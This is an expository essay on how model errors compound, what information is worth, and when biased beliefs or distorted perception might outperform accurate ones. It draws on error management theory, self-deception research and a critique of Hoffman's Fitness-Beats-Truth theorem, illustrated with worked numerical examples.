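The first sum is the harm done by getting this step wrong. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so their differences add up to zero, and subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the possible values puts each of them within R/(2(1 − γ)) of zero, so the first sum is at most εR/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is the harm done later. It is at most D, the largest value error at any state. Therefore

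D ≤ γεR/(2(1 − γ)) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma:

D ≤ γεR/(2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1 − γ appears in the bound because a single wrong step can affect all later rewards, and the other because the model may be wrong again at every step. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. So if a model misplaces half a percentage point of probability at each step, its estimate of a plan's value might be off by nearly half the maximum. With γ = 0.9, when the agent looks only about ten steps ahead, the same model's estimate can be off by at most 0.45 out of 10.

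These figures are worst cases, and no model can reach the 49.5. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace more probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. Their bound counts only the probability not yet misplaced. For the same numbers it is 33.1, and they construct a case that reaches it.

In one example, one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another gives nothing forever. The model wrongly predicts a 0.5 percent chance, at each step, of falling from the good state into the bad one. This is like an animal at a spring that never runs dry, but which the animal believes has a 0.5 percent chance each day of failing for good. The spring is worth 100, and the animal values it at 66.9. Whether the mistake does any harm depends on the alternatives. If another spring reliably yields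 0.6 a day, worth 60 in all, the animal stays where it is and loses nothing. If the other spring yields 0.7, the animal moves and loses 30.

Lobel and Parr also show that an agent that follows the best plan according to its model can lose up to twice the value error, because it may undervalue the plan that is actually best and overvalue the one it picks. The animal could lose 99 out of 100 by the older bound.

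An error in the probabilities does no harm if it only shifts probability between next states that have the same value, because the first sum in the derivation is then zero. Errors in states the agent seldom visits also have little effect on its estimate of what its present plan is worth. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) restates the lemma to weight each state's error by how often the plan reaches that state. Errors in seldom-visited states can matter more when the agent is choosing between plans, since an animal that wrongly thinks the next valley is barren may never go there and find out.

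When only the final state carries a reward, errors build up more slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the value error is then at most the number of steps times the probability misplaced at each step, plus any error in judging the final state. If the model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step, twenty steps can add at most 10 percent of the maximum reward to the error. The paper also shows that if an agent estimates the value of each option directly, without simulating the steps, its regret is at most twice the error of those estimates, however long the plan is. An agent can therefore know very little about how one state leads to another and still choose well, if it has another way to learn what its choices are worth.

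### What information is worth

Better information improves a model, but getting it usually takes resources. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) mention in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* that a blowfly's retina uses 8 percent of the fly's energy. The value of a cue is the best average payoff an agent can get using the cue, minus the best it can get without it.

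Suppose a risky patch yields 10 units of food on 70 percent of days and nothing on the rest, while a safe patch always yields 4. A forager that knows only this goes to the risky patch every day and averages 7 units. A perfect forecast would let it switch to the safe patch on bad days and average 8.2, a gain of 1.2 units a day. A weaker cue, such as the look of the morning sky, might raise the probability of a good day to 0.8 on two days in three and lower it to 0.5 on the third. The risky patch is the better choice whenever that probability is above 0.4, so the forager would still go there every day and gain nothing from the cue. If the cue instead moved the probability to 0.9 or 0.3, the forager would switch on one day in three and gain an average of 1 unit each time. The cue would then add a third of a unit a day, and the forager should ignore it if looking used up more than that.

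For the lineage whose unsuited offspring die, even the weaker cue is valuable. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that the gain in growth from using a cue here equals the mutual information between the cue and the environment. If 70 percent of years are wet, and a cue moves the probability of a wet year to 0.8 or 0.5, as the sky did, the mutual information is 0.067 bits. A lineage that adjusts its mix of offspring to the cue grows about 5 percent faster per generation, and after 100 generations it will typically be about a hundred times as large as one that ignores the cue.

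In a later paper with the same title, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) ask how much information the first spring rain gives a dormant seed. Mutual information measures how much the rain could benefit the seed's lineage if the lineage responds to it correctly. Suppose half of all years are wet and a cue, like the leaf colour that indicated berries, is right nine times out of ten. Compared with ignoring the cue, reading it correctly raises the lineage's growth factor by about 44 percent, and reading it backwards cuts the growth factor to a quarter.

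Mutual information also limits how much growth a lineage can gain from a cue when some of the unsuited type survive. Bergstrom and Lachmann prove this by comparing a lineage that sees the cue with one that doesn't. Suppose there are four equally common cues, each with its own best mix of offspring. The lineage without the cue can raise a quarter of its offspring according to each mix. In any year, at least that quarter will follow the right mix, so the cue can't multiply growth by more than four, which is two bits. The gain equals the mutual information if the lineage hedges both with and without the cue. It can be zero if the lineage produces only one type and the cue is too weak to change that.

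The upper limit assumes that all members of the lineage see the same cue. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) analyses populations in which each cell senses its surroundings individually. Some cells get a better signal by chance and leave more descendants, and on average this makes the signal worth more than its mutual information.

Knowing the odds precisely often raises growth much less than knowing what will happen this year. As *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* explains, a perfect forecast raises growth by the full entropy of the environment. With 70 percent wet years, that is 0.61 nats per generation. A lineage whose model puts wet years at 60 percent would gain only 0.0216 nats by correcting it, about a twenty-eighth as much. If it could make only one of these improvements, it would gain more from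 a moderately good forecast.

However, *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* argues that organisms may sometimes do better without more information, because collecting it takes resources. The paper describes a theorem that if collecting information took no resources, having more would never lower an organism's fitness, since the organism could always act as it would have without the information.

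### Flexible and fixed responses

In the chapter *Adaptive plasticity*, Godfrey-Smith (1996) uses this kind of reasoning to ask what cognition is good for. An organism with imperfect information about its environment can either adjust its behaviour to what it perceives or do the same thing every time. In this chapter he counts only the losses from wrong decisions. In the next, *The signal detection model* (1996), he lets organisms improve the cues they use and adds a penalty for the mechanisms that make them flexible.

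*The adaptive advantage of learning and a priori prejudice* (Sober, 1994) compares two animals that encounter tigers. The first believes that every tiger is dangerous. The second judges each tiger by whether it is wagging its tail. Suppose that 80 out of 100 tigers are dangerous and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The first animal makes 20 mistakes per 100 tigers. If the tail is a reliable sign 75 percent of the time, for dangerous and harmless tigers alike, the second makes 25.

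By Bayes' rule, a wagging tail lowers the probability of danger from 80 to 57 percent. At 57 percent, running is still the better choice, so an animal that understood the sign would behave just like the prejudiced one. If the sign were right 90 percent of the time, a wagging tail would lower the probability to 31 percent, and the flexible animal would make only 10 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a cue like this is useful only if it is right more often than the best fixed response.

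Turner and colleagues derive a more general condition. Flexibility is worthwhile only if the total cost of the needless flights it prevents, minus the total cost of the dangers it misses, exceeds the cost of the sensor. With the 90 percent sign, the flexible animal avoids 18 needless flights per 100 tigers but fails to run from 8 dangerous ones. If a missed danger costs more than 2.25 times as much as a needless flight, the animal does better to run from every tiger, even if looking at the tail costs nothing.

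The same change in the environment can therefore push two populations to evolve in opposite directions. In Turner and colleagues' model, when predators become deadlier, animals with poor senses evolve to stop responding to cues, because the harm from missed dangers now outweighs the benefit of flexibility. Animals that already miss few dangers because their senses are good keep responding to cues, and natural selection improves their senses further.

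Another disadvantage of learning is that a run of unusual experiences can teach an animal the wrong lesson. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* credits Sober with the point that instinct is more reliable, so evolution will eventually replace learning with instinct if all else is equal. All else is often not equal, and learning has the advantage when the environment changes too fast for natural selection to keep inherited responses up to date.

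Learning also takes time. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, used mathematical analysis and artificial agents to find out when a learned strategy beats a built-in one. This depended on how uncertain the environment was, how complex the task was and how long the agent lived. A built-in response was best for things that stayed the same from one individual to the next. It was also best in some cases where adjusting to the environment would have been very useful, because the agent could not learn quickly enough to benefit within its lifetime. Suppose a forager loses 6 units of food by testing two unfamiliar patches, then gains an extra half unit per visit from knowing which is better. It needs 12 visits to make up the loss. If it will live to make only ten visits after the test, it should rely on an inherited preference, but if it will make a hundred, testing leaves it 44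 units better off.

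## When a biased belief serves better than an accurate one

An animal that runs from every tiger, including harmless ones, behaves as if it believed that all tigers are dangerous. Suppose an animal loses 100 units of fitness if it stays when a predator is near, and 1 unit if it flees when there is none. If a rustle in the bushes has probability p of being a predator, the animal loses 100p on average by staying and 1 − p by fleeing. It loses less by fleeing when 100p > 1 − p, so it should run whenever p is above 1/101, or just under 1 percent.

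Suppose 2 rustles in every 100 come from predators, and an animal loses 1 unit by running needlessly and 100 by ignoring a predator. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always runs makes 98 mistakes and loses 98 units, while one that never runs makes 2 mistakes and loses 200. Always running is therefore better, but it doesn't require a biased belief, because an animal can run from a rustle while believing that it is probably the wind. Some psychologists have nonetheless concluded that natural selection favours biased beliefs wherever one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

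### Error management

The psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that the mind predictably errs in whichever direction did less harm over evolutionary history. They used the theory to explain why men overestimate women's sexual interest, which is a false positive. The theory also predicted a false negative, that women would underestimate men's commitment. They found this underestimation in a study of 217 people and again in one of 289.

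Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, derived the theory from signal detection theory, the mathematics of making decisions on noisy evidence. In their main example, an animal sees something in the grass that could be a snake or a stick. It does best to treat the thing as a snake when

P(evidence | snake) / P(evidence | stick) > [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [cost of a needless retreat / cost of a missed snake].

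Suppose that sticks are nine times as common as snakes and that a needless retreat does an animal 1 unit of harm. If missing a snake also does 1 unit of harm, the animal should retreat only from a sight that snakes produce more than nine times as readily as sticks do. If missing a snake does 50 units of harm, the required ratio falls from 9 to 0.18, and the animal should retreat even from a sight that sticks produce five times as readily as snakes do.

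By the same formula, scepticism can also be the better policy. Haselton and Nettle imagine a woman judging whether a man will stay to help raise a child, when 60 percent of men would. The harm to her is 5 units if she turns away a man who would have stayed, and 30 if she accepts one who deserts her. She should therefore accept a man only if the evidence she has about him is at least four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would leave.

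The physician Randolph Nesse calls the cautious version of this idea the smoke-detector principle. People put up with an alarm that goes off when they burn toast, because an alarm that never did might also miss a real fire. Nesse applied this to the body's defences, such as coughing and anxiety. Much coughing is probably unnecessary, since suppressing it with medicine often does little harm, but failing to cough when it matters can be dangerous.

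### Caution without a false belief

Haselton and Nettle write that by "adopting a belief" they mean behaving or reasoning as if it were true. McKay and Efferson (2010) argue in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that this merges biased behaviour with biased belief, which the theory needs to keep separate. Behaviour is biased if an agent makes one kind of mistake more often than the other, while a belief is biased if it departs systematically from what Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence. A winnowing machine, which blows chaff away from wheat, can behave in a biased way without having any beliefs. If losing wheat is worse than keeping chaff, the farmer turns the blower down, and the machine fails to remove chaff more often than it blows wheat away.

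For an agent that always takes the better option, the probability needed to justify caution is 1/(1 + z), where z is the harm from the worse mistake divided by the harm from the milder one. This threshold is 50 percent when the two mistakes are equally harmful, 20 percent when one is four times as harmful as the other, and 1 percent when it is 99 times as harmful. Much of the drop occurs at low values of z, so even a modest difference in harm can make an agent with accurate beliefs very cautious.

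McKay and Efferson imagine that George Clooney loses so little from a rejection that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1 percent chance of being interested. If he knows that exactly 2 percent of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98 percent of the time. An observer might think he is deluded, although his belief is accurate.

The snake example works the same way. When the evidence favours a stick by 5.5 to 1 and sticks are nine times as common as snakes, the probability of a snake is about 2 percent, which equals the threshold 1/(1 + 50) to within rounding. An animal that follows Haselton and Nettle's rule could therefore retreat even if it knew that it was almost certainly looking at a stick.

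We therefore can't tell what an animal believes from its caution alone. An animal that puts the chance of a predator at 2 percent and one that puts it at 60 percent will both run from every rustle if fleeing takes little enough effort. McKay and Efferson add that an agent might become more cautious by overrating the danger, the harm it would do, or the chance that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Infinitely many combinations of these would produce the same behaviour.

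The two animals behave differently when fleeing means giving up more food. Suppose the chance of a predator is still 2 percent, but the animal is feeding at a rich patch, where a needless flight forfeits food worth 10. An animal that stays loses 2 on average, while one that flees loses 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. The threshold for fleeing has risen to 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the animal with the accurate belief stays. The one that believes the chance is 60 percent flees, and loses 7.8 more on average than if it had stayed. Its exaggeration did no harm when a needless flight forfeited little food, because the accurate animal would have fled too.

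Hunger can also change the best action. Johnson et al. (2013) point out that organisms should avoid risks when food is plentiful and dangers are few, but may do better to take them when starvation threatens. A bird that needs 5 units of food to survive the night should prefer a patch with a one-in-three chance of 10 units to a safe patch that always gives 4. It can make that choice while judging its chances accurately, and go back to the safe patch the next day if it has eaten well.

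A biased belief that helps in one situation can also cause trouble in others. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and survives more often as a result. Christopher Stephens analysed such cases in a 2001 paper on when true beliefs are an advantage and, according to a reader's comment under Leiter's *Evolution does not select for veridical perception*, concluded that the error is useful if it is confined to predators. If everything looked closer than it was, the animal would also underestimate the distance to its food.

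Even an error confined to one domain can outlast its usefulness. Haselton and Nettle note that people are predisposed to fear snakes and spiders but not electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous to most of them. An exaggerated fear that evolved can't adjust when the danger shrinks within a few generations.

### When the alarm is the belief

McKay and Efferson's reply works best for an agent that holds a probability and compares it with a threshold. A simple animal may have only an alarm that makes it run, with no separate belief to keep accurate. Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, describes two such mice. The first runs whenever anything approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The second runs only if the thing smells like a cat and has visible whiskers.

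Suppose a jumpy mouse flees from everything that approaches, while a calm mouse flees only when it sees whiskers. Each mouse is approached by 98 harmless things and 2 cats, one without visible whiskers. If a mouse loses 1 unit for each needless flight and 100 for each cat it fails to flee, the jumpy mouse loses 98 units and the calm mouse loses 100. The jumpy mouse does slightly better, even though 98 of its 100 alarms are false and the calm mouse has no false alarms. If food is so scarce that a mouse loses 2 units for each needless flight, the jumpy mouse loses 196 and does much worse.

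"Reliable" can mean two things here. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes Cartesian reliability, the probability that a belief is true given that the animal holds it, from Jamesian reliability, the probability that the animal holds the belief given that it is true. The jumpy mouse scores 2 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second, while the calm mouse scores 100 percent and 50 percent. Which mouse represents cats more accurately therefore depends on which measure is used.

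An animal that formed beliefs only when it was certain would avoid false ones but miss most of what happened around it. *Hypotheses that attribute false beliefs* (2020) uses natural selection to show how organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none. Those that take risks end up with some false beliefs as a by-product of forming enough true ones.

Daniel Dennett replied to Stich that conditions in which selection would favour false beliefs are rare. Nanay doubts this, because dangers and shortages are common. But he thinks that one class of representations, those that guide movement, has to be right. An animal that eats apples may do well to treat every red, round thing as an apple, but to eat one, it needs to know where the apple is, how wide to open its hand and how much force to use in lifting it. Similarly, the jumpy mouse can survive a hundred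 false alarms about the cat, but it will die if it is wrong about where its hole is when a real cat comes.

### When the decision rule cannot change

McKay and Efferson allow that a biased belief can improve behaviour if something stops the agent from having or using an accurate one. They give an example from hearing. Using loudspeakers moving on cables, the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues found that people judge a sound growing louder to be closer and faster than a matching sound growing quieter. Neuhoff suggested that this bias helps people get ready in time. McKay and Efferson answer that people would do better still if they judged the arrival time correctly and then got ready early.

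Suppose an animal always ducks at the moment it expects a falling branch to arrive, and cannot change this habit. Its estimates are right on average, but half are a second early and half are a second late. Ducking late does 50 units of harm, and ducking early does 1 unit for each second of waiting, so the average harm is 25.5 units. If the animal expected every branch a second sooner, it would duck on time half the time and two seconds early the other half, and the average harm would fall to 1 unit. The bias therefore helps this animal, but an animal with the original estimates and a habit of ducking a second before the expected arrival would do just as well.

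In *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013), biologist James Marshall and colleagues distinguish biased beliefs from biased outcomes and argue that biased beliefs can be part of an optimal system. They also argue that a good explanation of a biased belief has to include the constraints imposed by the machinery of the mind, since natural selection might otherwise have changed the decision rule and left the belief accurate.

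It is unclear what the constraint might be. McKay and Efferson suggest that brain circuits for Bayesian inference may take too much energy, or that improving judgement in one area may worsen it in another. They think the second suggestion fits badly with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of many specialised parts. If the part that deals with snakes works independently of the rest, selection should be able to tune its threshold without distorting anything else. A shared belief about distance that guides dozens of actions is harder to adjust safely, but biasing such a belief would also do the most damage.

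### Looking for the beliefs themselves

To find a biased belief, researchers need a task in which a biased and an unbiased person would act differently. Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett used such a task in 2009, a computer game about foraging. Players saw a series of successful and unsuccessful searches and predicted whether the next search would succeed. They earned the same amount for every correct prediction, so wrongly predicting success lost them no more money than wrongly predicting failure. The series was as random as coin tosses, yet players tended to predict streaks, as if fruit grew in clumps.

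McKay and Efferson found the result suggestive but inconclusive. No strategy is better than any other at guessing coin tosses, so a player who knew that the series was random might still predict streaks out of habit. They proposed telling players beforehand that the series contains exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. If the first two searches succeed, only 48 of the remaining 98 will, so a failure is slightly more likely. A player who keeps predicting that successes will follow successes will lose money, so doing so would be better evidence of a false belief.

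The studies of sexual interest come closer to measuring beliefs. In an experiment by Antonia Abbey, a man and a woman who didn't know each other talked while hidden observers watched. Male observers judged the women to be more sexually interested than female observers judged them to be. Both groups saw the same conversations, so it seems at least one was biased. But McKay and Efferson mention that men and women might instead bring different but reasonable expectations from their upbringing. In that case, their judgements should converge once they have watched for long enough.

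A biased person can still be accurate about many things. In Haselton and Buss's studies, men and women agreed closely about which behaviours on a date signal more interest or commitment than others, with correlations above 0.9, but the men overestimated women's interest across the whole range. Haselton and Nettle conclude that selection should produce both good discrimination and a bias when telling cases apart is important and one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other.

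Fear can distort what people report seeing. In an experiment by Jon Maner and colleagues that Haselton and Nettle describe, people watched a frightening film clip and then looked for traces of hidden emotion in photographs of faces that were actually neutral. After the clip the participants, who were mostly White, saw more anger in men's faces, especially those of Black and Arab men. This looks like a bias in belief, since the participants were rating the faces and didn't have to act on what they saw. It doesn't follow that the error made anyone safer, and it can clearly harm the people who are misjudged.

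Superstition is another case where belief is hard to separate from behaviour. B. F. Skinner gave pigeons food every 15 seconds whatever they did, and some developed rituals such as walking in circles. Haselton and Nettle think selection would favour this tendency as long as the ritual takes little effort and real control over events would be valuable. But a pigeon that knew the odds would also circle if circling used 1 unit of energy and had a 5 percent chance of producing food that supplied 100 units. People in similar experiments report a sense of control, which is better evidence of a false belief, though Helena Matute found that this sense disappears when they get explicit feedback that their actions have no effect.

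### Rivals and audiences

A belief can also be useful because of how it affects other people. In Dominic Johnson and James Fowler's model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one does, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger takes the resource. Each claims it only when it thinks it is the stronger, which neither can judge perfectly. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfident individuals spread as long as the resource is worth enough compared with the harm from fighting.

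The reason is that the rival may give up without a fight. Call the value of the resource r and the cost of fighting c. Suppose an animal has a 40 percent chance of winning any fight, and its rival will contest its claim 60 percent of the time. Claiming the resource then yields, on average,

0.4r + 0.6(0.4r − c) = 0.64r − 0.6c,

which is positive if r is more than about 0.94c. If the resource is worth twice the cost of fighting, claiming it yields 0.68c. An animal that correctly thinks itself the weaker gets nothing under the model's rule, because it never makes a claim. One that overrates its strength makes the claim and gains. If the resource is worth only half the cost of fighting, the overconfident animal loses 0.28c each time.

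As with the falling branch, the false belief makes up for a bad rule. An animal that knew its real chances and considered that the rival might back down would claim the resource in the first case and leave it in the second. Marshall and colleagues criticised models of this kind, among other explanations, as incomplete.

Overconfidence has a further advantage if rivals can see it. Suppose that a confident manner reduces the chance of a fight from 60 to 30 percent. If the resource is worth twice the cost of fighting, c, the average gain from claiming it rises from 0.68c to 1.34c. An animal with accurate beliefs could get the same benefit if it could bluff convincingly.

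William von Hippel and Robert Trivers argue in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011) that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Liars may give themselves away through nervousness or the mental effort of keeping a story straight. Someone who believes what they are saying shows no such signs, and may also get a lighter punishment if it turns out to be false. In this explanation, a biased belief helps because people can't fully control how they appear to others, a limit that is easier to verify than a shortage of neurons for Bayesian inference.

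Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 people in all. Participants first did a difficult mental task. The researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before the meeting, this half was more overconfident than the other half in private ratings of their own performance, apparently because they expected to persuade someone.

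The researchers also tested whether confidence made people more persuasive. They gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, so some became more confident than others who had done equally well. The more confident participants were more persuasive in the meetings. Greater ability can't explain the difference, because chance had raised their confidence.

These results are stronger evidence that a bias can be useful than observations of cautious animals are, because the researchers measured beliefs directly and changed them independently of performance. But the meetings were short, and the reward came from impressing a stranger. Someone whose overconfidence helps them get a job may still be overconfident when doing it. Suppose overconfidence raises their chance of getting a job worth 50 to them by 10 percentage points, an average gain of 5. If it also leads them to take on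 a project that fails and loses them 20, they would have been better off with an accurate belief about their ability.

### Positive illusions and depressive realism

In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett accept that natural selection has favoured a false belief only if the belief itself is beneficial. It isn't enough for a generally useful system to produce some errors. Exaggerated fears don't clearly meet this test, because a policy of acting cautiously can give the same protection without a false belief. McKay and Dennett conclude that positive illusions, people's inflated opinions of themselves, do meet it, and that evolution has disposed people to form them.

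Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They believed these illusions help people be happy, care about others and work productively. Haselton and Nettle cite a review of more than 70 studies from nine countries, in which people tended to think their own lives were improving while life in their country was getting worse. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers.

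Such findings show that many people are optimistic about what they control, but not that the optimists do better because they are wrong. Haselton and Nettle argue for optimism on the grounds that failing to try can be a worse mistake than trying and failing, but a person with accurate beliefs would also try when the odds justified it. If an attempt costs $1 and has a 10 percent chance of earning $20, it is worth making even for someone who expects to fail.

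A high opinion of oneself is also different from an inflated one. A gifted student and a mediocre student may both think they are gifted, but only the second is mistaken. Sarah Humberg and colleagues separated the two in a 2019 study and found that people with a high opinion of their abilities tended to be better adjusted, whether or not the opinion was justified. The benefits that earlier studies attributed to inflated self-views may therefore have come from thinking well of oneself, which a capable person can do without error.

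Other research suggests that mistaken hopes make people less happy. In a 2021 paper, David de Meza and Chris Dawson used surveys spanning 18 years to compare British adults' expectations about their finances with what happened. People whose expectations were about right had higher long-term well-being than either optimists or pessimists. This correlation doesn't establish that realism made them happier, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people generally need illusions to feel well.

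Depressive realism, the idea that depressed people see themselves more accurately than other people do, long seemed to support the claim that illusions may help keep people well. The idea goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979, in which students judged how much control pressing a button gave them over a light. Students who were not depressed sometimes thought they had control when they had none, while depressed students were more accurate.

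In a preregistered 2022 study, Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the test with 246 online workers and 134 students. They used a version of the original task and a separate test of overconfidence, and asked people to judge their control both during the task and at the end. They found no evidence that people with more symptoms of depression were less prone to overestimate their control or to be overconfident. The study doesn't settle whether most people overestimate their control, but it removes one of the main reasons to think that doing so protects them from depression.

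## Perception tuned to payoffs and perception tuned to truth

An animal that exaggerates the danger from predators is wrong about the odds, but it is still right that there are predators. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks perception departs much further from reality. According to his interface theory, natural selection shaped the senses to show animals what things are worth to them, and generally not what those things are like. He compares perception to a computer desktop. The icon for a letter may be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the stored file is neither. People can open or delete the letter without understanding the circuits, and a picture of the circuits would only get in their way. Hoffman suggests that colours, shapes and even space and time are like the icon, and that the real world may contain nothing that resembles them.

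Philosophers had made similar claims for centuries. Hoffman's version attracted attention because he and his colleagues supported it with evolutionary simulations and later with a theorem.

### A choice of three territories

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) treats a perceptual strategy as a rule that assigns an internal state, or percept, to each state of the world. A naive realist strategy copies the world exactly. A critical realist strategy may leave things out or merge them, but the relations among its percepts match relations in the world, much as a subway map keeps the order of the stations. An interface strategy can be any rule, so both kinds of realism are special cases of it. If perceiving took no time or energy, the best interface strategy would do at least as well as the best realist one. The important question is whether the best rule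 is a realist one.

In their simplest game, two agents take turns choosing among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. An agent with the "truth" strategy sees exactly how much food each territory has and picks the best one left. An agent with the "simple" strategy sees a territory as green if its food is above a certain amount and as red otherwise, and picks a green one at random if there is one. When the two strategies compete, the simple agent chooses first, because seeing more takes longer. The truth agent also uses more energy, which the researchers subtract from its payoff.

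The best boundary between red and green is 100/√3, or about 58 units. With that boundary, the simple strategy averages 69.7 units when it chooses first. A blind choice would average 50.5 and perfect vision 75.5, so one bit of information about each territory provides about three quarters of the benefit of perfect vision. The table gives the average food for each strategy against each opponent, before subtracting any energy used.

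| Strategy and order of choice | Against simple | Against truth |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, choosing before truth | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Truth, choosing after simple | 55.1 | 63.0 |
| Simple, if a coin toss decides who goes first | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Truth, if a coin toss decides who goes first | 65.3 | 63.0 |

When simple always goes first, it does better than truth against either opponent, so it spreads until truth is extinct. If a coin toss decides who goes first, truth does better against either opponent and simple dies out. Simple wins the original game because it is quicker. Its percepts are coarse but not misleading, since every green territory has more food than every red one.

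A case where distorted perception wins requires a payoff that rises and then falls. Mark and colleagues point out that such payoffs are common, at least for resources an animal can have too much of. They found that interface strategies could drive both kinds of realist to extinction when competing with them.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too fresh nor too salty. Salinities from 1 to 11 have payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog sees each pool as either red or green and has to choose between two randomly picked pools of different salinity. If it sees salinities 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, its average payoff is 13.9. If its percepts have to keep the order of salinities, so that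 everything red is on one side of everything green, the best average it can get is 12.0. Choosing at random averages 10.2.

The frog with the interface does better because it groups very fresh and very salty water together as bad. This helps in this example only because the frog has too few percepts to tell every salinity apart. A frog with 11 percepts, one for each salinity, would average 14.9 if it knew what each salinity was worth.

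### Three foods and two percepts

Prakash and colleagues tried to show that perceiving the truth is a disadvantage even when it uses no extra time or energy. Their Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem compares two strategies that have the same percepts. An agent with the Truth strategy finds the most probable state of the world for each percept, then picks the percept whose most probable state has the highest payoff. An agent with the Fitness-only strategy averages the payoff over all the states that could have caused each percept, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the percept with the highest average.

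Their example has three foods, which one could call nuts, berries and leaves. Nuts are worth 20, berries 4 and leaves 3. One item of food in seven is a nut, three are berries and three are leaves. A nut or a leaf looks red a quarter of the time and green the rest of the time, while a berry looks red three quarters of the time. In 28 typical items, the colours divide up like this:

| | Nuts (20) | Berries (4) | Leaves (3) | Average payoff |
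|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look red | 1 | 9 | 3 | 65/13 = 5 |
| Look green | 3 | 3 | 9 | 99/15 = 6.6 |

A red item is most probably a berry, and a green one is most probably a leaf. Berries are worth more than leaves, so the Truth agent always picks red and averages a payoff of 5. The Fitness-only agent picks green and averages 6.6, because a nut is three times as likely to look green as red. The Truth agent doesn't account for nuts, because a nut is never the most probable food for either color.

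Both agents know every number in the table, and all the numbers are correct, so their models of the world are equally accurate. They differ only in how they use those models. The Truth agent ignores everything except the most probable food, while the Fitness-only agent uses all the probabilities, as textbook decision theory recommends. As a result, the Truth agent has a regret of 1.6 per choice and the Fitness-only agent has none. The example is a good argument against acting on one's best guess as if it were certain, but not against having an accurate model.

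The Fitness-only agent depends on its model. Suppose it wrongly believes that only one item in a hundred is a nut and the rest are half berries and half leaves. It will expect 3.8 from a red item and 3.5 from a green one, pick red, and average 5, just like the Truth agent.

If payoffs can change, the animal also needs to know how often each colour means each food, not only the average payoff for each colour. Prakash and colleagues argue that their theorem holds for changing payoffs, because the same payoffs apply to both strategies at any moment. But suppose the animal has eaten so many nuts that another would do it no good. A red item is now worth 3.5 on average and a green one 2.6, so red is now the better choice. An agent that knows how often each colour means each food can work this out at once, but one that has stored only the old averages, 5 for red and 6.6 for green, will keep picking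 green until experience corrects it.

Both strategies in the theorem perceive the same things. Dalla Riva instead describes the theorem as a contest between two ways of perceiving, one of which wastes percepts on differences that don't affect fitness. That description fits the frog and her two percepts well, but not the theorem.

Prakash and colleagues explain that they gave both strategies the same probabilities only so that the two could compete. They reject the idea that perception infers states of the objective world. In their view, the brain uses one set of percepts to infer a richer set, and neither need resemble the world. In the abstract of their 2021 article, they therefore state the theorem as a conditional. If perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that only maximises expected payoff does better than one that estimates the true state. But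 the winning strategy also makes that inference, because it must judge how probable each food is before it can average over them. Its success therefore gives no reason to drop the assumption that perception involves such inference.

### How often the two strategies disagree

That Fitness-only never picks a percept with a lower average payoff than Truth does is true by definition, because it picks the highest average. The theorem adds an estimate of how often it will do strictly better. Over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, it puts the probability that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction at no less than

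(|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of percepts. With 4 percepts this is one third, with 11 it is 80 percent and with 101 it is 98 percent. With 3 percepts it is zero and with 2 it is −1, so for agents with three percepts or fewer the formula says nothing. The animal choosing between red and green food is one of these.

The formula in the 2017 manuscript comes from counting the cases in which both strategies have the same favourite. With n percepts, there are n such cases. The manuscript divides n by n(n − 1)/2, which it describes as the number of ways of pairing territories. The result, 2/(n − 1), is supposed to be the probability that the favourites coincide, but with two percepts it equals 2, which is impossible for a probability. The error is in the divisor, which counts only pairs of different territories and so includes none of the cases in which the favourites coincide.

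The two strategies' choices are related because both use the same payoffs and probabilities, and a percept whose most probable cause is valuable will tend to have a high average payoff as well. If the strategies instead picked independently and at random from n percepts, they would pick the same one with probability 1/n. With four percepts, they would then differ 75 percent of the time, and the manuscript's figure of one third would be an underestimate.

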